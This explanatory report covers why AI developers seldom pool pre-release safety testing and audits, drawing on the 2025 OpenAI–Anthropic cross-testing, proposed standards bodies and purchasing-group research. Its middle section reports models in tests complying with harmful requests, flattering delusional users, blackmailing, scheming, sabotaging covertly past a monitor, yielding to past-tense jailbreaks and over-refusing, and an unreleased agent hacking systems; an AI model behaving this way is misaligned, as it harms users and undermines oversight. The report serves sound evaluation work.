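# Why AI developers rarely pool safety testing and audits before release

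## What shared testing and shared audits are

Shared testing is any arrangement in which two or more frontier AI developers pool tests, testers, results or money to find out how dangerous their models are. Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test each model before release, mostly alone or with an outside evaluator that each company has found for itself. A shared audit is a wider inspection that several organisations commission together, or whose report they all agree to accept.

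### Evaluations, audits and who does them

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards before its release. In an early and fairly typical example, OpenAI gave one American and one British government institute temporary access to its model o1 before its launch in late 2024. The institutes asked the model questions and graded the answers, mostly by machine. They also gave it tasks on a virtual computer with software tools, let it work until it succeeded or ran out of steps, and had scientists observe how it worked. The American institute was part of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models the American team tested. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release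 and called them preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

An audit includes more than testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An auditor does both, with deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish. For example, an evaluator might report that a model is poor at hacking. An auditor would also want to know whether the company ran the tests it said it ran, how it makes safety decisions and how well it guards the model against theft. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist in AI.

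Developers do much of the testing themselves, and outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, do some of it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) find in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these evaluators have typically worked through an API, which lets other software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. Companies have largely decided for themselves whether to invite them. In their safety frameworks, OpenAI promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise it "as appropriate". The law is starting to narrow companies' discretion. A 2026 Illinois statute requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute.

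A few outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, now have almost as much access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee does. Charnock and colleagues date the first such assessment to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Governments also test models. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can see what a malicious user could do with them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Earlier agreements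 with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under revised terms, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

### Four ways to pool the work

In cross-testing, each developer runs its own tests on a rival's model. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 on models they had already released. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they later came close to another deal.

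Companies could instead pay into one body that tests for all of them. The AI industry has no such body. The closest thing is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several large developers share safety and security information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the fund as supporting independent research into the risks of frontier models, so it is a grant-maker. A testing body would need permanent staff, access to every member's unreleased models and time for testing in the launch schedule.

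A third possibility is one audit report that many parties accept. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, works roughly this way. Manufacturers pay for certification because customers avoid products without it, and customers rely on the mark instead of testing products themselves. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, so that businesses and government agencies could all read one independent assessment of a model instead of each attempting their own. An audit consortium is a group of organisations that commissions audits together or accepts the same report.

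Finally, developers could buy evaluators' services jointly, much as hospitals buy gloves and drugs through purchasing groups to get better terms. One contract would set the same rules on access and confidentiality for every developer. No case of this among frontier developers has come to light. Current practice is closer to Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

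### Methods, results and promises to act

Whichever form they choose, developers have to decide whether to pool methods, pool results or promise to act on results. The obstacles get much bigger from the first of these to the last.

Methods are the tests themselves: question sets, simulated environments, and grading software. Anthropic, for example, has released several of its tests for other developers to use. A company that does this gives away some research effort and reveals what it worries about, but rivals learn very little about the company's next product. The one real drawback is that a published test can end up in a model's training data, and after that a good score may only mean that the model was trained on the answers. Evaluators avoid this by keeping some questions private, which limits how much of a test they can share.

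The industry has also begun to share results, which are facts about a particular model. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* lists collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, among the things members have since shared.

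Results from before a release are more sensitive because they reveal to a rival that a model exists, roughly how good it is and perhaps when it will launch. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers the related case of what companies might disclose before they train a model. Belfield notes that competition policy sometimes treats release dates and cost structures as sensitive commercial information, and that companies may fear competitors would change their own release plans to beat the dates they learn about. An attacker could also use an unflattering result to find a model's weak spot, and a plaintiff could use it to show what the company knew. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer protections for companies that share information responsibly.

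A promise to act commits developers to a particular response to test results. For example, they might agree that none of them will release a model that fails a certain test until its maker has fixed the problem. Felstead's list of possible collaborations includes an agreement to pause development when a model breaches a safety threshold. A company that makes such a promise can lose sales, and maybe its lead.

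*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models why it is hard for a lab to slow down alone. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Faster labs have a better chance at a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab has at stake. A lab acting alone has two reasons to go too fast. It ignores the losses that its own catastrophe would impose on the others, and it knows that if it slows down, another lab will probably take the prize. If all the labs slow down equally, the second reason disappears because their relative positions stay the same. This is an argument for labs to promise jointly to slow down. But rivals that agree to hold back their products are also agreeing to restrict output, which can draw antitrust scrutiny.

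The obstacles also add up as developers share more. A developer that hands over a test loses very little. One that hands over results loses some secrecy, and one that promises to act on them, such as by delaying a release, gives up part of its control over its launch date. Such a promise usually brings the problems of sharing results too, because companies can't act jointly on a result they refuse to show each other, and a shared result means little unless the other companies have some understanding of how the tester got it.

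### The case for pooling, and the puzzle

The most obvious gain is less duplicated work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies will not want to arrange access in many different ways for government institutes in different countries, supply the same information repeatedly, or undergo repeated tests that produce the same evidence. The same applies to private evaluators, especially when a launch is waiting on the results.

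Duplicate testing can still be useful, as the o1 tests show. The British institute also ran 47 hacking challenges, most of which it had developed privately. On the tasks it rated at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. So the American team found o1 ahead of the models it was compared with, while the British team found it behind the best one on those tasks. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, and the American gap was only four challenges out of 40. If the two governments had agreed on a single set of questions, they would have got one of these results with no sign that the other was possible. This seems a good reason to pool the results of different tests before merging the tests into one.

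Shared testing and audits also let outsiders find things insiders miss. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that designing a test scenario involves so many choices that no single research team can explore all the useful ones. Brundage and colleagues report that the American and British institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

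Pooling could also make results comparable. Developers now mostly write their own tests and publish their own scores, so readers have little basis for judging which of two models is safer. Cross-testing only partly solves this. OpenAI (2025) cautioned that its scores for Anthropic's models and its own were not exactly comparable, because it had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own far better. Developers also don't make it easy for others to repeat their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one company 10% for replication by third parties because its policy mentioned outside evaluators but not having them repeat the company's evaluations. An auditor who worked with several developers could compare them directly and help each adopt good safeguards used by the others.

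Companies also have a conflict of interest when they assess their own safety. A safety team inside a company with a launch date is under pressure to narrow its questions or sign off early. In 2026 METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and poorly chosen questions. Anthropic probably would not have published that finding about its own report.

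Still, much of this is a case for outside testing rather than for pooling. A developer that hires METR gets an independent check without involving a rival. But this arrangement doesn't compare it with other developers, save effort across the industry, or give it an evaluator that can risk displeasing it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. A body funded by six developers could keep operating if one withdrew its money. CAISI comes closest to being a common tester, since it has agreements with five rival developers, but it is a government agency focused on national security.

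AI developers rarely pool their testing and audits, though pooling brings real gains they can't get alone and doesn't seem especially hard to do. OpenAI found the tests in the 2025 exercise mostly straightforward to run. The companies also say they want outside scrutiny. In September 2026, several of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. Six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have each agreed to hire their own external auditor by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The signatories will also pool methods to some extent, by meeting regularly to work out standards and best practices (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). But the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing, and it leaves each company to deal with its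 own results.

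## What AI developers have tried to test together

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and on 27 August they published the results in parallel reports. OpenAI called this the first major exercise of its kind between two AI labs. No second one is publicly known. Several more ambitious plans followed in 2026, but none is yet known to have led rivals to test each other's models or pay for a common tester.

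### The 2025 exercise

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already available to paying customers. Each company used the other's public API, and the only special arrangement was that each relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models and block dangerous requests. With those filters on, many of the tests would have measured the filters rather than the models. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings of each other's models, but neither committed to acting on the other's findings. In Anthropic's report, Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of the independent evaluator Apollo Research for helping to arrange the exercise.

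The exercise didn't include any unreleased models, although OpenAI must have had one nearly ready. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the testing ended and three weeks before the reports came out, so Anthropic's findings didn't cover that model.

Anthropic tested what a model would try to do if it had the chance, such as help a criminal or protect itself from replacement. An AI agent based on Claude did much of the work, playing the user in long simulated conversations and making up whatever documents and tools the scene needed. Researchers gave the agent 250 different starting instructions, including one to pose as a partner in a wealth management firm that was about to push all its clients into high-risk investments. Another copy of Claude then graded the conversations, usually with no indication of which model it was grading. The scores are averages over about 1,000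 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns.

GPT-4.1 went along with the wealth management scheme. It proposed a portfolio that included leveraged funds and cryptocurrency for a 68-year-old widow who had said she worried about volatility. The portfolio would have roughly tripled the firm's annual fees. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also gave detailed help with much worse requests, including requests for improvised bomb recipes and advice on planning attacks on sporting events. Anthropic had given the models background instructions that encouraged them to cooperate, and a simple direct request was then usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

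Overall, Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, meaning at least as good at avoiding harmful behaviour of this kind. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In the worst cases, a model first urged an apparently delusional user to seek help, then encouraged the delusion a few turns later. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. However, o3 was the most likely to refuse a reasonable request, doing so in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

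Companies don't often publish evidence that a rival's product is safer than their own, so the exercise was probably more than marketing. But o3 did no better than the Claude models in another experiment, where Anthropic had a Claude-based agent look for bad behaviour 50 times in each model, with no set method. When Anthropic put the models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

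OpenAI tested four other things, including whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's. In a typical test, the developer gives the model a password to keep secret and the user tries to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on this test.

The Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. Putting the question in the past tense worked best on Claude. For instance, both Claude models described effective tactics for promoting racism when asked about tactics people had used in the past. But when OpenAI's researchers reviewed the failures by hand, they concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader explained most of the gap between the two companies' reasoning models. In one case, a landlord wanted help hiding discrimination from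 prospective tenants. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful screening criteria, and the grader marked this as a failure.

The companies' models differed most in hallucination, or making up facts. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in these tests, and they were often wrong when they did answer. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. OpenAI had restricted the use of tools such as web browsing, which made the test harder than ordinary use. OpenAI also tested for scheming, which roughly means deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden goal. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least. Claude Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering.

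### Why the scores are hard to compare

The exercise showed that a test designed for one company's models may not work properly on another's. Anthropic ran most of its conversations through software that it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of all transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues write that their software almost certainly caused these mistakes. In a test of covert sabotage, a model had to complete an innocent task and a harmful one without a monitoring system detecting the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but the researchers attributed most of the difference to their software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

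Other biases ran in the opposite direction. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from human testers who had attacked OpenAI's models until they found something that worked. Claude did very well against these prompts, as OpenAI expected, since the testers hadn't been looking for Claude's weak points. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults and had to alter them to run them on o3 and o4-mini, so the 9% and 1% figures can't be usefully compared with those of other models.

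The exercise was therefore more useful for finding problems than for ranking companies. If GPT-4.1 will explain how to make a bomb, that is worth knowing whatever software it was running on, but a small difference in average scores is much less informative.

Each company's access to the other's models was also limited to roughly what a paying customer would get, apart from the relaxed filters. Anthropic therefore had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools didn't work with it.

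OpenAI was keen on further rounds and thought that more standardised testing software would make them easier. Bowman and colleagues were pleased with the precedent but expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because working closely with another developer takes a lot of organising and often requires expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought it might be more practical to publish tests for everyone to use, which would pool methods without requiring two companies to coordinate. Both companies said that their newer models did better on some of the problems, but neither credited the other's tests for the improvement.

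### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

On 1 August 2025, after the testing but before the reports came out, news broke that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to the Claude API. The stated reason was unrelated to the exercise. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the run-up to the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this "a direct violation of our terms of service", which forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products.

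OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that companies routinely evaluate other AI systems to measure progress and improve safety, and that OpenAI's own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Both statements appear in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

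That exception is not clear-cut. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. A company that asks Claude about self-harm may want to find out whether Claude is safe, to make its own model better than Claude, or quite possibly both, and Anthropic would see much the same queries in each case.

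The cut-off didn't stop the 2025 exercise, but it showed that a developer can suddenly lose access to a rival's model and that the two sides may disagree about what the access is for. A contract could settle in advance when access can be withdrawn and what it can be used for.

### The contract of 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers had worked earlier that year on a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. According to udn's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese summary of the report, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both would promise not to retain the other's data from the testing.

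The contract would have given testers much the same access as in 2025, but it would have been legally binding and added a rule about data. The rule was presumably meant to prevent distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A tester collects thousands of a rival's outputs, and a company that kept them could use them for training.

Accounts differ about what happened next. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reported in September that the companies were "negotiating" the agreement. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they had abandoned it "for unknown reasons".

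Neither version is well supported. Mint relied on The Information, whose headline used the past tense "neared" to describe the companies' progress toward a deal. Ehsan was quoting a podcast's summary of the news. The Korean broadcaster SBS probably comes closest to the truth in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. It cites a person with knowledge of the talks, who said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the agreement before a serious security incident at OpenAI in July. Both companies declined to comment. The lawyers most likely worked on the contract early in 2026 and had stopped by September, but nobody has confirmed that the companies signed or abandoned it, and nobody involved has given a reason. Ehsan suggests that the companies feared legal liability and didn't want to show a rival where their models break. This is plausible, but it is Ehsan's own analysis.

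The July incident also shows the weakness of a contract that covers only released models. According to SBS, an unreleased OpenAI agent spent four days hacking into OpenAI's own systems and those of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Even if the contract had been in force, Anthropic would have had no access to that agent.

### Musk's proposal for peer review

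Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, suggested in an interview that *The Economist* published on 23 July 2026 that the leading AI companies give each other a week or two of early access to new models. They would also hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company reported a security problem that the developer was not working to fix. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release, but he thought competitors could and that they would "keep each other honest".

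This would have been a big change, because even members of the Frontier Model Forum don't share unreleased models with one another, and xAI wasn't a member in July.

A week or two isn't much time for testing. In 2025, the two companies spent about a month on it, using mostly existing tests, and took about seven more weeks to publish. AI agents can do much of the work quickly. Each of Anthropic's 50 free-ranging investigations per model took about half an hour. But OpenAI's trouble with its automatic grader suggests that people still need to check the results. A rival could probably find a glaring problem in two weeks, but it would have more difficulty showing that there wasn't one.

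Musk repeated the idea at the All-In Summit on 15 September. Ehsan quotes him as saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a lab released a model after a rival had warned about it. The threat of a lawsuit would give the rival's warning some force even without a regulator. It would also give a company's lawyers a good reason to deny rivals access to the model.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". But Sam Altman of OpenAI had already backed a different plan, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which each company would host embedded evaluators. No developer has publicly agreed to give its rivals early access to its models.

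### A common standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a different proposal on 14 July, nine days before Musk's interview appeared. He wanted a single organisation to test every developer's models, instead of having rivals test each other's. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American brokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

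Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, describes how the proposed body would work. It would write tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. It would update the tests every quarter, since old tests stop being informative. Industry would supply most of the staff and computing power, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models 30 days before general release. The process could become mandatory once the body had shown that its tests worked.

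This was the fullest form of shared testing that anyone at a frontier developer had proposed. It would pool money, staff and methods, and cover unreleased models. It would also avoid one of the problems with cross-testing, because a company would show its new model to a neutral tester rather than a competitor. Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

A working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had met several times since July to discuss an AI safety standards body, most recently in the second week of September, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet in *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* made the talks public in mid-September, just after Amodei had published an essay, on 12 September, that called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.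 Altman said that the main labs would have to set up a standards body even if the government didn't support one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies needed no antitrust waiver for their safety discussions.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, but there was no consensus on how to proceed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and was not part of the talks, had just accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to the biggest companies deciding who would write them.

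In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) notes that the labs had first wanted federal oversight but by the end of September were reportedly planning a body of their own. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo gives more detail in *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, again from reporting by The Information. The authority would be independent of the government and turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards. The companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible chief executives. People close to the plan thought that CAISI, the government's testing centre, might lack the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models.

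The three companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or only write standards, and this matters more than anything else about the plan. If it only wrote standards, the companies would pool only their methods, and each could go on testing alone without showing the authority any unreleased models. To run tests itself, the authority would need early access to every member's models, and it would learn things about each company that the others would very much want to know.

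There is no confirmation that the companies have founded the authority. In late September it had a provisional name but no chief executive, and the companies expected it to start work at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Claims that it already exists are probably based on the plan. Meanwhile, the companies have made other arrangements for outside scrutiny.

### The White House accord and separate auditors

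The leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities during training and after release, give an internal team the power to check this work, submit to an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It names no auditors and sets no penalties.

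AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, argues that the accord asked for less than the companies had been demanding in public, and only for things they already did. This criticism is mostly fair for the safety teams and board committees, but less fair for the auditor. Developers had hired outside evaluators before, but not auditors in the full sense that Brundage and colleagues describe. They may still not hire any, since the accord leaves the choice to them.

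The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some with the White House in December, as Stan reported. By the end of December, when the auditors are due, each company must also have an internal team to monitor safety and a published timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

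The accord calls for monitoring during training, so in principle it covers unreleased models. But it doesn't call for any company to show such a model to a rival or a shared tester.

OpenAI had already announced separate agreements in November 2026 with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), which it said would help it meet its commitments under the accord. The evaluators get far more than API access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of models saved partway through training, and conversations with the researchers responsible. Apollo will examine selected models, some of them unreleased, to see whether they could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will study models while OpenAI is still training them. METR will assess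 alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

So OpenAI is giving outside evaluators much deeper access than it gave Anthropic in 2025 or would have given it under the draft contract. This is easier because the evaluators don't sell a competing model. OpenAI also has more say over the terms when it hires an evaluator itself, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have sought significant control over what evaluators can publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

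Some developers are starting to use the same evaluators anyway, because there are so few to hire. METR has worked inside Anthropic and has a contract with OpenAI. Its staff may soon know more about how the two companies' safety work compares than either company does. But they will have learned this under separate agreements, so how much they can share will depend on what each company allows.

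## Why organisations stay out of joint purchasing groups

Public bodies have bought goods and services together for more than a century, and private companies have increasingly done the same. Researchers have asked many of these organisations why they join purchasing groups, stay out of them or quarrel inside them. Frontier AI developers aren't known to hire evaluators jointly. They are few and have said little about why they mostly work alone, so purchasing groups are a reasonable place to look for barriers that might also affect them.

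Joint buying usually saves money, but it is normal in some fields and rare in others. American hospitals began forming local purchasing groups in the early twentieth century, and by the end of the 1990s these had merged into a handful of national organisations, according to *Hospital purchasing alliances* (2020). RAND's *Pooled purchasing* (1999) found that about a quarter of American businesses bought health insurance through some kind of pool in 1997.

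### Companies that have never joined

*Purchasing consortia and electronic markets* (Huber, Sweeney and Smyth, 2004) provides the most useful evidence on non-members. It reports a survey of 400 companies in the car and electronics industries in Ireland and Germany, of which 128 replied (32%). The survey covered electronic purchasing consortia, which are purchasing groups that do much of their work online. Only 7% of the companies belonged to one and only 18% planned to join, so most of the respondents who described problems with these groups had never been members.

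The "overwhelming concern" of organisations that stayed out was that they would lose control over their purchasing and expose themselves to antitrust law. They also disliked sharing data with other companies, doubted that the other members would be trustworthy or committed, and thought that custom-made parts were unsuitable for joint buying. Some had no particular objection and were waiting to see which providers did well. Technology was a much smaller obstacle than people and organisations.

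Huber and colleagues don't say what percentage of companies gave each reason, so this ranking is only rough. It also ranks worries, some of which may have been mistaken. The antitrust worry had some basis. Mayer Brown's *GPOs not just for the healthcare industry* (2020) explains that American antitrust agencies ask whether joint buying by competitors will standardise their costs or encourage them to share sensitive information. But a purchasing manager who ticks a box about antitrust may have had legal advice or just a vague sense that talking to competitors is risky, and the questionnaire answer wouldn't show which.

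Companies' actions are better evidence than their stated fears. Companies in the same industry that ran an online marketplace together, as carmakers did with Covisint, had already done much of the hard work of joint buying: they had found partners, built some trust and agreed on standards. Yet Covisint promised on its website never to combine one carmaker's purchases with another's, and not to offer pooled buying of any car parts. It left open only pooling things like office and cleaning supplies, within the limits of competition law.

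Huber and colleagues attribute the lack of joint buying at Covisint, the carmakers' marketplace, to antitrust concerns, since the carmakers together would have dominated the world market for parts. They thought Covisint was being very cautious, because it didn't even combine carmakers' orders for raw materials with those of their own suppliers, which was common practice in the industry. None of the other industry-run marketplaces in their survey offered joint buying either.

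Antitrust law seems to have affected companies' choice of partners more than their decision to buy jointly. Companies in the survey said that only 15% of consortia were made up of direct competitors. Most teamed up across industries, partly to avoid antitrust problems and partly to keep proprietary data from rivals. This may be why the survey found no link between how concentrated an industry was and whether its companies joined. However, only about nine of the 128 companies (7%) were members, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

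The companies that did join seem to have done fairly well. Huber and colleagues report that they saved an average of 5.4% of purchasing costs, after the costs of taking part. However, members didn't rate their purchasing as any more efficient or effective than non-members rated theirs. The saving is worth having, but a company already nervous about lawyers and rivals could reasonably decide to do without it.

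### Hospitals that already buy together

Hospital buyers in the Netherlands gave quite different answers. In *Collaborative e-Purchasing for Hospitals*, Kusters and Versendaal (2011) first reviewed 98 papers on joint purchasing and listed 34 obstacles, each of which appeared in 14 to 36 of the papers. High coordination costs, meaning the time and money members expect to spend working together, appeared in 29.

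Counts like these show what researchers write about, which may partly reflect what they read in each other's papers. So in early 2010 Kusters and Versendaal asked hospital buyers how far they agreed that each of the 34 was an obstacle, on a scale from one to five, and analysed 44 replies. Six obstacles averaged 3.5 or more, and 22 averaged at least 3, the neutral score. Kusters and Versendaal judged 14 obstacles most important, including coordination costs, loss of control and a lack of flexibility over the steps of the process. Legal issues scored far below neutral.

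Antitrust was an overwhelming concern for carmakers and a minor one for hospitals, probably for two reasons. First, hospitals in different towns hardly compete, and a group of Dutch hospitals is a small customer in the world market for gloves. Second, the hospital buyers surveyed had plenty of experience with joint buying. They reported 1,184 joint purchases in 2009, or about 27 each. If a hospital's lawyers had forbidden joint buying, its staff would have been less likely to answer the survey, or at least to count as experienced.

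The sample has other weaknesses. Kusters and Versendaal give no response rate, and they found some respondents through the business network of Negometrix, a purchasing consultancy where Kusters worked. Three quarters of the respondents were senior buyers, and none was a procurement director. Senior buyers know how tedious it is to coordinate with other hospitals but are less likely to know what worries the board or the legal department.

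These buyers' actual purchases are more informative than their ratings. The most common kind of joint purchase, at 41%, was piggy-backing, in which an organisation uses a contract that another has already negotiated. In another 32%, one hospital bought for the rest, and in 24% an outside company ran the group for a membership fee. Groups set up for a single joint project made up only 3%, and there were no "program groups", whose members aim to learn from each other and standardise what they buy. In about 97% of joint purchases, then, someone did most of the work on the others' behalf, so hospitals were willing to buy together as long as it involved little joint work.

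Software can reduce the work of joint purchasing. Experts consulted for *Horizontal Collaborative e-Purchasing for Hospitals* (Kusters and Versendaal, 2013) suggested video meetings, shared documents and tools that show all members how a purchase is progressing. But Kusters and Versendaal concluded that software has more immediate potential to help with obstacles in the process than with social ones, such as a lack of trust.

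Loss of control is also hard to fix with software because it often reflects a real conflict of interest. *Should an organisation join a purchasing group?* (Nollet and Beaulieu, 2005) draws on earlier research and on interviews, mostly with health-care managers in Canada and the United States. It describes a purchasing group as an extra link in the supply chain, with objectives that may conflict with those of some members. For example, a group gets its best price by ordering one brand of glove for everyone, but surgeons at one hospital may prefer another brand. Because this was an interview study, it can explain how the conflict arises but not how often it keeps organisations out.

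Some hospitals have also drifted away from groups they had joined. *Hospital purchasing alliances* reports that American hospitals bought somewhat less through national groups in 2014 than in 2004, and identifies hospitals' own contracts with suppliers as a source of pressure on the groups. FTI Consulting's *Healthcare Providers Have Spoken* (2021) found that large hospitals and health systems were starting to move away from their existing arrangements. It had only 40 respondents, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits a pattern in which the biggest members have the least reason to stay.

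### Groups that fail

*Critical success factors for managing purchasing groups* (Schotanus, Telgen and de Boer, 2010) used a large survey of small groups whose members work closely together to compare successful groups with unsuccessful ones. In the successful groups, members had joined voluntarily, put in enough effort, all contributed knowledge, kept sending the same representatives, communicated, and divided the savings fairly. Trust and formal structures were important for starting a group but weren't enough to make it succeed.

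Cause and effect are hard to tell apart here, because people in a failing group may well say that others aren't doing their share or are taking too much of the savings, whatever made the group fail. The survey also covered only groups that had got started, so it can't show what prevents groups from forming.

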